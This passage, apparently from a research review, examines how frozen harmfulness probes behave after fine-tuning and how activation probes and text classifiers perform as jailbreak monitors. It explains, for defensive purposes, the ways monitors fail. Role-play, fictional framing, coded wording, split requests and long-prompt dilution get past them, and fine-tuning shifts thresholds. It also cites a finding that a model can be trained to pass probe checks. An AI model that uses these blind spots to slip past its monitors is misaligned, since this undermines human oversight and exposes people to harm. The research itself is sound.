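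The probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, lost separation at the template's last token in every fine-tune, even where refusal survived. Fine-tuning on any data should cause some change at this token, because this is where the model computes the first token of the answers it is learning to give. The harmfulness probe followed refusal much more closely. It kept more of its separation than the length probe did in the fine-tunes that preserved refusal, and less in those that weakened it.

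At the request's last token, the length probe held up after fine-tuning as well as the harmfulness probe did. This kind of fine-tuning apparently preserves many kinds of information there, so the survival of the harmfulness signal may not be specific to harm. A probe that had learned only the style of AdvBench would therefore also have passed the main test.

The results for XSTest and the unseen sources are therefore more informative than the near-perfect AUROC. On XSTest, which controls for alarming words, retention at the request's last token was still 0.96. On the unseen sources, it was 0.84 where refusal weakened, and AUROC fell by at most 0.07. Most of the signal at the request survives on this harder material, though calling it intact would slightly overstate the result.

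The contrast at the template's last token is also weaker on XSTest. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the fine-tunes that weakened refusal retained slightly more of the separation between XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts than those that kept refusal intact. The close link between this token and refusal may therefore depend partly on which requests are used.

### Where and when the change appears

At the template's last token, the two groups of fine-tunes begin to diverge between 30% (OLMo-2-13B) and 69% (Qwen3-32B) of the way through the model. Retention at this token is lowest in the last third of the layers. In five of the eight models, the difference is visible by the halfway point, so it can't come only from the last layers computing the next word. At the request's last token, retention stays near 1 at every depth.

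Cao and colleagues also tested one seed of each LoRA run during training. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final value of 0.45. Harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order would be expected if the change at this token caused the loss of refusals, but some other change in the weights could have caused both. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

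### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Harmful fine-tuning trains the model directly on the behaviour that refusal training discouraged, so it seems more likely to damage the signal. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. After 100 examples, refusal rates fell from above 0.9 to at most 0.06.

They applied frozen probes at the template's last token, at four depths in each model and with three seeds, which gives 72 cases for the models trained on 100 examples. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 and was higher than the best bag-of-words classifier's in 67 cases. The old threshold did much worse, with an accuracy of at most 0.60 in 49 cases on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, where guessing would give 0.50. Accuracy tended to be lower where the average score had moved further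 (rank correlation −0.80).

These AUROCs are lower than Cao and colleagues' partly because the prompts are harder to tell apart. Lee and colleagues took both the harmful and the harmless prompts from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, so a probe could not separate them by source. But their test was easier in another way, because they evaluated the frozen probes on the same prompts used to fit them. For Llama-3.1-8B, they also tested the probes on entirely new prompts. AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for the word-based classifier, so in the worst case the hidden states predicted harmfulness barely better than the words alone.

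#### Moving the threshold

Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the threshold using only harmless prompts. They kept the probe's weights and reset the threshold so that 95 of 100 harmless prompts scored below it. They tested this in four models on 200 harmful prompts and 100 other harmless ones. A monitor that never flags anything would be 33% accurate on this mix.

Before the repair, the old threshold did no better than that in some cases. Afterwards, accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. In Llama, the repair improved accuracy in eight of twelve cases and lowered it in the other four. On the new prompts, Llama's average accuracy over harmful and harmless requests rose from 60% to 71%. The false alarm rate was 4% to 9%, near the intended 5%, so most of the remaining errors were harmful prompts that the probe missed.

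#### Restoring refusal with clean hidden states

When Lee and colleagues patched clean hidden states into Llama, refusals returned abruptly, and the same happened in the other five models. After training on 100 harmful examples, the average depth at which refusals returned ranged from 47% of the way through Tulu-3-8B to 81% in Yi-1.5-9B. In every model, refusals returned at a deeper point after 100 examples than after the smallest number that had removed refusal, but the depth did not rise steadily in between.

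Restoring only the refusal direction brought back few refusals in Llama, so fine-tuning had damaged more than that direction. Freezing the layers identified by patching did not preserve refusal in any of the six models when they were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples steadily reduced how strongly harmful requests activated the directions associated with refusal.

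#### Evidence from refit probes

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests from HarmBench. The team refitted probes on each modified model, and these still had an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers. Their curves nearly overlapped with those of the aligned models.

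Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't show that the signal kept its old form, because the probes were refitted. The requests came from CySecBench, a cybersecurity dataset, and there was no word-based baseline, so it's unclear how much of the separation came from vocabulary.

### Why the signal survives

#### The distinction comes mostly from pretraining

A few hundred training steps may leave the harmfulness signal in place because refusal training didn't create it. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that, with identical input tokens, the aligned version's AUROC was only 0.026 to 0.043 higher than the base version's at every depth they tested.

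In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They applied probes to what the attention and MLP steps add to the residual stream. Harmfulness was already decodable in the base models, and the later training stages did not systematically increase the probes' AUROC.

Those stages did strengthen the model's push towards refusal. To measure it, Weng and colleagues used the logit lens to compare a set $R$ of tokens associated with refusing and a set $C$ associated with complying:

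$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $z_v(h)$ is the logit of token $v$. If the combined probability of the refusal tokens is 20 times that of the compliance tokens, RES is about 3. The researchers recorded how much each step in each layer changed RES, then subtracted the average change for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. A step that pushes every prompt equally towards refusal therefore scores zero.

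In all 18 pairs, the MLP steps' total contribution across layers was larger in the chat model. The median share of their positive contributions coming from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. The two kinds of model received differently formatted inputs, which could explain some of the change. In six pairs with identical inputs, the chat models' MLPs still contributed more towards refusal, but the pattern across layers varied. The probes on fine-tuned models also fit this account, since Cao and colleagues found that, at the template's last token, the loss of separation was largest in the MLP outputs.

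High AUROC in a base model isn't enough to show that pretraining taught it about harm. In a forum post, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and found very high AUROC even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. When they reworded the test prompts, early AUROC fell towards the 0.6–0.8 range for some categories of harm, so vocabulary accounted for much of the initial separation.

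The steering results are better evidence. Directions from the earliest checkpoints did not reliably control refusal in the finished chat model, but those from about 100,000 pretraining steps onwards had modest, predictable effects. The model therefore seems to have formed a usable harmfulness direction well before its refusal training. The direction shifted more when supervised fine-tuning began than between any other consecutive checkpoints, and directions from after that shift steered the chat model much more effectively. The model learns the distinction during pretraining, but later training changes how the model represents it and how strongly it affects refusal.

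#### Refusal training changes mainly the start of the answer

The other part of the explanation is that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. Qi and colleagues gave base models harmful requests and began the answers with the opening of a refusal. When the opening was "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. Neither model had any refusal training, but both had learned from ordinary text how a refusal usually continues, so refusal training mainly needs to make the opening more likely.

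Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would concentrate on the start of a refusal. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the usual training loss is $-\log p$, and training pushes that token's logit up in proportion to $1-p$. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, $1-p$ is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way and the next word has a probability of 0.95, $1-p$ is only 0.05, so the model learns very little from the later words.

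Real probabilities are less extreme. In the two Llama base models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5, far below 1. Later tokens should therefore still have some influence on training, so the argument explains only why learning is concentrated at the start of the answer.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when someone fine-tunes an aligned model on harmful answers, because the model assigns the lowest probability to the opening words of those answers. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that its output changed most in the first few tokens. Six weight updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model computes the first of those tokens at the template's last token, where frozen probes lose their separation. The request comes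 earlier in the sequence, and supervised fine-tuning does not train the model to produce any particular output there.

Fine-tuning can affect more than the start of the answer. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful cybersecurity data and grouped 110 requests by the probability of a refusal at the first token. For 32 requests this probability was at least 0.9, yet for 22 of them the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. Even base models tend to continue a refusal once they have begun it, but fine-tuning had weakened this tendency in the Qwen model.

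### The routing account

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that a model keeps its representation of harm after benign fine-tuning but loses the late computation that routes it to a refusal. Training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% for 100 examples and 44.8% for 5,000.

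Conflict between the new examples and the model's safety training does not fully explain the damage. When Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety by one measure, the share of harmful answers still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers a different explanation for why harmless data can weaken refusal, which is that the training moves the model from caution towards ordinary answering, whatever the examples are about. Harmful answers disappeared when the target responses in the training examples were refusals. This result fits the explanation, but training a model to refuse would probably have this effect whichever explanation is correct.

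#### Refusal words that lose to compliance words

Guo and colleagues used the logit lens at the position where the model computes the first token of its answer. In a version of Llama that they had first given extra refusal training, refusal words became more probable through the late layers and overtook compliance words. After benign fine-tuning, the scores of the refusal words still rose, but those of the compliance words rose earlier and further. The model had therefore kept a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but its tendency to comply was now stronger.

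This result complements Cao and colleagues' but does not quite repeat it, because the logit lens shows which words the model favours, and Guo and colleagues did not measure the harmfulness signal at the request.

They also found that replacing the final layer's hidden state with the one from the model before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. However, the model does almost nothing after the final layer except convert the hidden state into token scores, so replacing that state should restore nearly the whole margin wherever the damage began. Cao and colleagues saw the change in the middle layers of several models, so the damage probably starts earlier and takes effect in the final layer.

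Guo and colleagues' other evidence for the final layers is an estimate of how strongly small changes to each weight matrix would affect the probability of a refusal. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP, while the corresponding figure for science questions was 1.2-fold. But the estimate uses the same kind of gradient as training, which tends to be larger when the target text is less probable. Some of the increase may therefore only reflect that the model had become less likely to refuse.

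#### How easily refusal returns

Further training on only ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero in the model fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 safety examples did the same for the model fine-tuned on 5,000. This quick recovery is easier to explain if the model still distinguishes harmful requests. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Guo and colleagues checked the repaired models with general benchmarks, which would not show whether the models also refused more harmless requests.

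Supplying the beginning of a refusal also reduced harmful answers without further training, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most refusal training. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the safety representations survive. But Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in base models, which never had refusal training, so the result mainly shows that the model can still continue a refusal.

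The routing account is broadly plausible, since the harmfulness signal at the request survives fine-tuning while the model's first words change. The claim that the break lies in the final layers has much less support. The account also rests on only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether it holds for much larger ones.

### Benign and harmful fine-tuning compared

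After benign or harmful fine-tuning, harmful requests still mostly score higher than harmless ones, but a threshold set before fine-tuning can fail at the template's last token. The evidence from the request's last token is much stronger for benign fine-tuning. For harmful fine-tuning, it comes mainly from a few models whose harmfulness scores Zhao and colleagues found almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues did not take measurements at that token.

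| | Benign fine-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen readings at the request's last token | AUROC at least 0.9987 in 138 models | Scores barely changed in a few models |
| Frozen AUROC at the template's last token | At least 0.981 | 0.750–0.995 after 100 examples |
| Old threshold at the template's last token | Misses a median of 39% of harmful requests where refusal weakened | At most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 cases |

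The studies in the table used different requests, and their probes started from different levels, so the table is only weak evidence that harmful fine-tuning damages the signal more. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of training to the same models and test them on the same prompts.

The scores may also move differently. In the benign fine-tunes, only the scores of harmful requests moved. Lee and colleagues say their thresholds failed because the whole distribution shifted, but they averaged the movement over all prompts, so the harmful ones could account for most of it.

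### What remains untested

The probing studies of fine-tuned models cover open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues used only English training data, and Lee and colleagues used a single harmful dataset and at most 100 examples. Neither group tested whether the harmfulness signal that remains at the request could help restore refusal.

Reasoning models are harder to study because fine-tuning can change whether they reason. Cao and colleagues ran their LoRA experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which originally completed its reasoning on 249 of the 288 harmful requests. After training on the instruction datasets, it almost stopped reasoning, so they could not compare its refusals before and after. The probe results were similar to the earlier ones. Retention was 1.01 to 1.04 at the request's last token in all 15 fine-tunes. At the template's last token,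 where this model begins to reason, it was 0.60 to 0.70 after the instruction datasets.

That position may be the wrong place to look for refusal in such a model. Weng and colleagues studied six Qwen reasoning models without further fine-tuning. They could decode harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only when the final answer began. A study of fine-tuned reasoning models would also need to probe the start of the final answer.

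A larger gap is that none of the probing studies of fine-tuned models has tested what reinforcement learning does to the harmfulness signal. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers by rewarding some more than others, whereas all the fine-tuning in these experiments trained models to reproduce answers from a dataset. *Bait* (2026) cites several studies that found reinforcement learning with a harmful reward damaged safety more than harmful supervised fine-tuning did, while preserving the model's other abilities. Those findings concern the models' behaviour, not their internal representations.

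## What this means for safety monitors

A monitor can miss a jailbreak even when the model's hidden states still contain a harmfulness signal, because it reads only the text, looks at the wrong layer or token, or applies an outdated threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built monitors that read the hidden states of their closed commercial models, so the evidence on monitoring extends beyond open-weight models.

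### Text only

A text monitor, even one that is itself a language model, can't read the hidden states of the model it guards. It therefore misses harm that is disguised in the text but represented in those hidden states.

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers monitored text, using one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past them. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in coded language, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Disguises like these also make the answers worse. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and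 49% in the other.

Anthropic then replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It still reads only text, but it can recognise a code that the prompt sets up. It can therefore detect some harm that isn't visible in the prompt or the answer alone.

Text monitors have one clear advantage over probes. Fine-tuning the guarded model doesn't change a separate classifier's weights, so it can't shift that classifier's scores for a given text.

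### The last layer

Guard models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard label text as safe or unsafe using only their last layer. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, argue that this wastes information in the earlier layers. When they fitted a linear probe at every layer of Qwen3-4B, the middle layers did best, with an average F1 of about 79.

Other evidence is more favorable to the last layer. Sim and Park found it nearly as good as the best single layer in nine models. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large Claude model to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that would add roughly 25% to the large model's running cost. Fine-tuning a guard model can also change all its layers, so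 its last layer may contain information that an ordinary chat model's last layer lacks.

The main risk for a monitor is a jailbreak whose signal of harmfulness fades late in the network. When Liu and colleagues put a fictional framing before harmful requests to Qwen3-4B, probes in the early layers flagged most of the prompts, but probes in the final layers missed most of them. A monitor that reads only the last layer would fail here because the signal is in the earlier layers. The signal might also be at other tokens, since all these probes read the end of the prompt. In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiments, most of the signal was still present in the late layers at the tokens of the request itself.

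### One token

A monitor that reads only one token can miss a harmful request if the signal is at another token or has fallen below the monitor's threshold. Both problems occur at the template's last token, where role-play removes most of the signal and benign fine-tuning lowers the scores of harmful requests. Latent Guard avoids much of this by reading the last token of the request instead.

The template's last token is still useful for checking refusal. Among fine-tuned versions of a single model, Cao and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.93 to −0.69 between the separation remaining at this token and the rise in harmful compliance. An operator can therefore use this separation to rank the versions by how much refusal they have lost, without generating any answers. The comparison works only among versions of the same original model.

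*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of turning a conversation's hidden states into one score. Its probes are meant to detect "high-stakes" conversations, which could lead to significant harm. This category is broader than harmful requests because it includes people seeking medical advice. The probes were trained on synthetic conversations, using hidden states from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

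The probe that read only the last token did consistently poorly. Probes that averaged over all tokens did better, especially if they gave some tokens more weight. One of the best was an attention probe, which computes

$$s = \sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, $v$ scores how high the stakes are at that token, and $q$ determines the token's weight. The probe learns $v$ and $q$ from labelled examples.

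For harmful prompts, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that averaging over tokens diluted the signal, so they kept the last token. The results may differ because they trained on short descriptions, whereas the stakes of a conversation often depend on details spread throughout it.

An operator can also add text after the prompt to give a probe a better token to read. In the bioweapons study, Cunningham and colleagues added a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then probed the question's last token. This worked about as well as a probe that tracked a moving average over the prompt. But the guarded model has to process the added question, which they estimate takes about 3% more compute, compared with roughly 0.1% more for the moving average.

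### Several layers

A monitor that combines layers can catch a request that a single layer misses. Liu and colleagues designed their detector, Sentinel, to do this. No layer reliably caught every type of rewording across their open-weight models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, text added before the request weakened detection mainly in the deeper layers, while text added after it weakened detection mainly in the middle layers.

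To build Sentinel, Liu and colleagues fit a small neural network at each layer and keep the layers that separate harmful from harmless prompts well. They record how each of these layers responds to various rewordings, then select layers one at a time, skipping any that respond too similarly to one they have already selected. For Llama-3.1-8B this leaves layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. A final classifier reads the last token's hidden states from these five layers.

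Sentinel flagged 91% of the 5,000 jailbreak prompts in the PIJ collection. JBShield flagged 72%, and two other detectors that use the model's internals each flagged about 67%. These figures have no matching false alarm rate. Sentinel's training data are also narrow, with 1,000 prompts for explicit images as the harmful examples and 1,000 descriptions of home scenes as the harmless ones. A detector that flagged anything unlike a home scene would do very well on a collection of attacks like PIJ.

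Two tests that included harmless examples gave mixed results. Sentinel separated malicious from ordinary multi-turn conversations with 97% accuracy, so it doesn't simply flag everything unfamiliar. But on a mixed set of tweets and other short texts, its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary text classifier.

Combining layers doesn't fix a bad threshold either. With Qwen3-4B, Sentinel had a perfect AUROC on one benchmark of sexual, violent and hateful prompts but was only 88.6% accurate. Its scores ranked the prompts correctly, so the errors must have come from the threshold.

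SIREN, the detector that Jiao and colleagues propose, averages the hidden states over all tokens at every layer. From each layer's average, it selects the numbers most useful to a linear probe and multiplies them by a weight that ranges from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best. It then joins the results from all layers and passes them to a small neural network.

When built on Qwen3-4B, SIREN has only 14 million trainable parameters. It averaged an F1 of 86.7 on seven benchmarks, against 83.4 for Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model built on the same base. The comparison favours SIREN somewhat, because Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of those benchmarks. SIREN also beat the guard models on an unseen benchmark of reasoning models' outputs, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

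SIREN scored about 8 points higher than the best single-layer probe. Some of this improvement may come from replacing a linear probe with a neural network rather than from the extra layers. In these tests, SIREN read existing prompts and answers, including answers that other models had written. The results are therefore better evidence that SIREN can classify text than that it can detect what a jailbroken model registers internally.

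### Every token of a long prompt

A monitor that reads every token doesn't have to choose one, but it still has to combine many scores into one decision. McKenzie and colleagues' best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets that differed from their training data. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best text monitor caught 55%. The probe used about a millionth as much compute because it reused hidden states that the model had already produced.

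Some of the probe's errors came from how it weighted tokens. In one example, it correctly gave a high score to the word "jammer" but put more weight on "research" and "purposes", so it classified the request as low-stakes. Asking for a holiday itinerary before asking for instructions to harass people could also lower the score.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered a much larger version of this dilution in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of their test prompts contained whole code repositories and were about a million tokens long.

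Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, each of its tokens scores 10, and every other token scores −1. Despite the strong signal at the request, the average score is about −0.999, which is almost the same as for harmless code and far below any useful threshold.

Taking the highest score over short stretches of text avoids the dilution, but the risk of a false alarm then grows with the length of the prompt, and false alarms were already a problem in Doda's test. If each stretch of 10 tokens has an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the risk is 0.01% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 8.6% for a prompt of 900,000.

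The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest. It handled long prompts much better than the earlier designs:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
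| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe needed only short prompts for training. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute to train.

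The new design didn't solve the other problems. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of attacks disguised as stories, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when given the text. This may be because the signal is weak in such prompts or because the probe learned a different form of it, but the results don't show which. The probes also read only the prompt, so they can't catch harm that becomes recognisable only in the answer.

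Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies a case on its own when its score is very low or very high, and passes the rest to Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. Google has used these findings in the monitors it deploys for Gemini.

### The whole exchange

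A monitor that reads the answer has another chance to detect jailbreaks whose prompts look harmless in the model's internal representations. In Chua and colleagues' study, for example, automatically rewritten prompts produced little harmfulness signal, but the signal was strong during the answer.

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* monitors the whole exchange in two stages. A linear probe reads hidden states from all layers of the guarded model as it writes each token. If the probe's score rises above a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45.

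Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues address this by averaging the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens and then weighting the training loss at each token $t$ by

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar z_k}}$$

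where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A token with an averaged score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange has almost no effect. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the tokens where the probe comes closest to a false alarm, and training pushes those scores down.

Anthropic paid people to attack this system and its predecessors with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The cost column compares each monitor with the original one:

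| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

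In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. Cunningham and colleagues then ran it on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation for Claude Opus 4.

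The final system clearly costs less to run, but whether it is more robust is less certain because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. At the original system's rate, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, one or none would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The rate for the third system in the table would predict only 1.7, so the results can't show that the final system is more robust than that one. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

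A monitor that reads the whole exchange still doesn't help if neither side contains recognisable harm. Someone who spreads a harmful project over several innocent-looking conversations would get past this monitor and all the others. The probe can also lose its calibration if an update changes the guarded model's hidden states.

### When harmful exchanges are rare

Error rates that look low can be impractical when harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, and a first-stage monitor catches 95% of them with a 1% false alarm rate. It would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the system blocked all of these, fewer than 1 in 100 blocked exchanges would be harmful.

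If a second stage has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first stage's, it flags about 90 harmful exchanges and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the exchanges the system blocks are harmful.

Suppose benign fine-tuning then makes the first stage miss 39% of harmful exchanges, the median that Cao and colleagues found at the template's last token where refusal weakened. The first stage's recall, the share of harmful exchanges that it catches, is then 61%:

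| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Passed on at 95% recall | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Flagged by the second stage | about 90 | about 100 |
| Passed on at 61% recall | 61 | about 10,000 |
| Flagged by the second stage | about 58 | about 100 |

The system now misses 42 harmful exchanges instead of 10. The first stage clears 39 of them, and a better second stage can't catch those because it never receives them.

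The operator would probably not notice this from the volume of traffic. The first stage now forwards 34 fewer exchanges out of about 10,100, while random variation is around 100. Reviewing a random sample of the exchanges that the first stage clears wouldn't help much either, because a sample of 10,000 would contain a missed harmful exchange less than half the time.

The assumption of independent errors matters most for false alarms. If the first stage wrongly flags a harmless question about poisons, the second may well flag it too. If the second stage flagged 10% of the harmless exchanges it received, the system would block 1,000 of them instead of 100.

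A first stage can use a looser threshold because it doesn't block anything itself. After fine-tuning, the lowest AUROC Cao and colleagues measured at the template's last token was 0.981. At that AUROC, a threshold that sends 5% of harmless exchanges to the second stage would catch about 90% of harmful ones, if the scores for both groups are normally distributed with equal spread. The second stage would then receive about 50,000 harmless exchanges and wrongly flag about 500. Anthropic's probe escalates a similar share of traffic. Real harmful requests are probably harder to recognise than those in Cao and colleagues' test.

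### What to read and when to recalibrate

To detect harmful requests in the prompt, the request's last token is a better default place to monitor than the template's last token, but a detection threshold set there can still fail on new kinds of requests. Operators should therefore set the threshold using traffic like their own, including harmless questions that sound alarming.

Adapting a probe to a new setting may take fairly few examples. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding 32 labelled conversations from the setting where they would use the probes. With more examples, the probes did better than the best text monitor that relied on prompting alone.

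If prompts are long or contain several requests, the monitor should score short windows throughout the text and continue into the answer. A probe on any middle or late layer is a reasonable start, and adding layers takes little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. In their tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes with fewer layers missed more.

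Operators should check the threshold after every fine-tune, including short ones on harmless data, because much of the separation can disappear early in training. Shire and Kim's method, which uses only harmless prompts, won't detect this loss.

A more reliable check is to keep a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests and run them through each new version of the model. With only 100 harmful requests, a fall in recall from 95% to 61% would be obvious, since the sampling error is about 5 percentage points. If changing the threshold doesn't restore enough recall without causing too many false alarms, the operator can refit the probe, which recovers part of the loss.

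Cao and colleagues recommend reporting the frozen probe's results alongside the refusal rate for every fine-tuned model. An operator could then see whether a model that refuses less often still represents harmful requests as harmful.

### Combining probes and text classifiers

Probes and text classifiers often fail on different exchanges. On Anthropic's recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. A weighted average of the probe's and the text classifier's scores missed fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than an average of the two text classifiers' scores. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same attacks they used to compare the monitors, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

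McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a weaker text monitor could improve on the probe alone. The exception was their strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The probe could only match that monitor's best results, though it used less compute.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. This is plausible for role-play but less so for code obfuscation, where Chua and colleagues found little harmfulness signal in the prompt. A text classifier that can decode an obfuscated request may do better than a probe. But a probe may recognise coded language that confuses a text classifier, because the probe uses the hidden states of the model that has to understand that language.

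Running the text classifier only on exchanges the probe flags saves the most money, but the classifier can't catch what the probe misses. According to the bioweapons study, a weak first stage can give attackers an easier target. An operator could instead run a small text classifier on all traffic alongside the probe and escalate an exchange if either flags it.

Suppose that the small classifier in the example above catches 80% of harmful exchanges and its errors are independent of the probe's. Even with the probe's recall at 61%, the two together would send 92 of the 100 harmful exchanges to the second stage. If the small classifier also flags 1% of harmless exchanges, the second stage would have about twice as many exchanges to check. The extra classifier would also be expensive. In Anthropic's earlier system with two text classifiers, the small one that screened all traffic accounted for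 about 77% of the monitoring cost. Adding it makes most sense when the operator can't test the probe after every change to the model.

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, found that a developer can train a model to pass behavioural and fixed-probe checks while it stays close to harmful behaviour. Audits that perturb the model can reveal this. Attackers can also defeat probes by optimising against them, so McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions.
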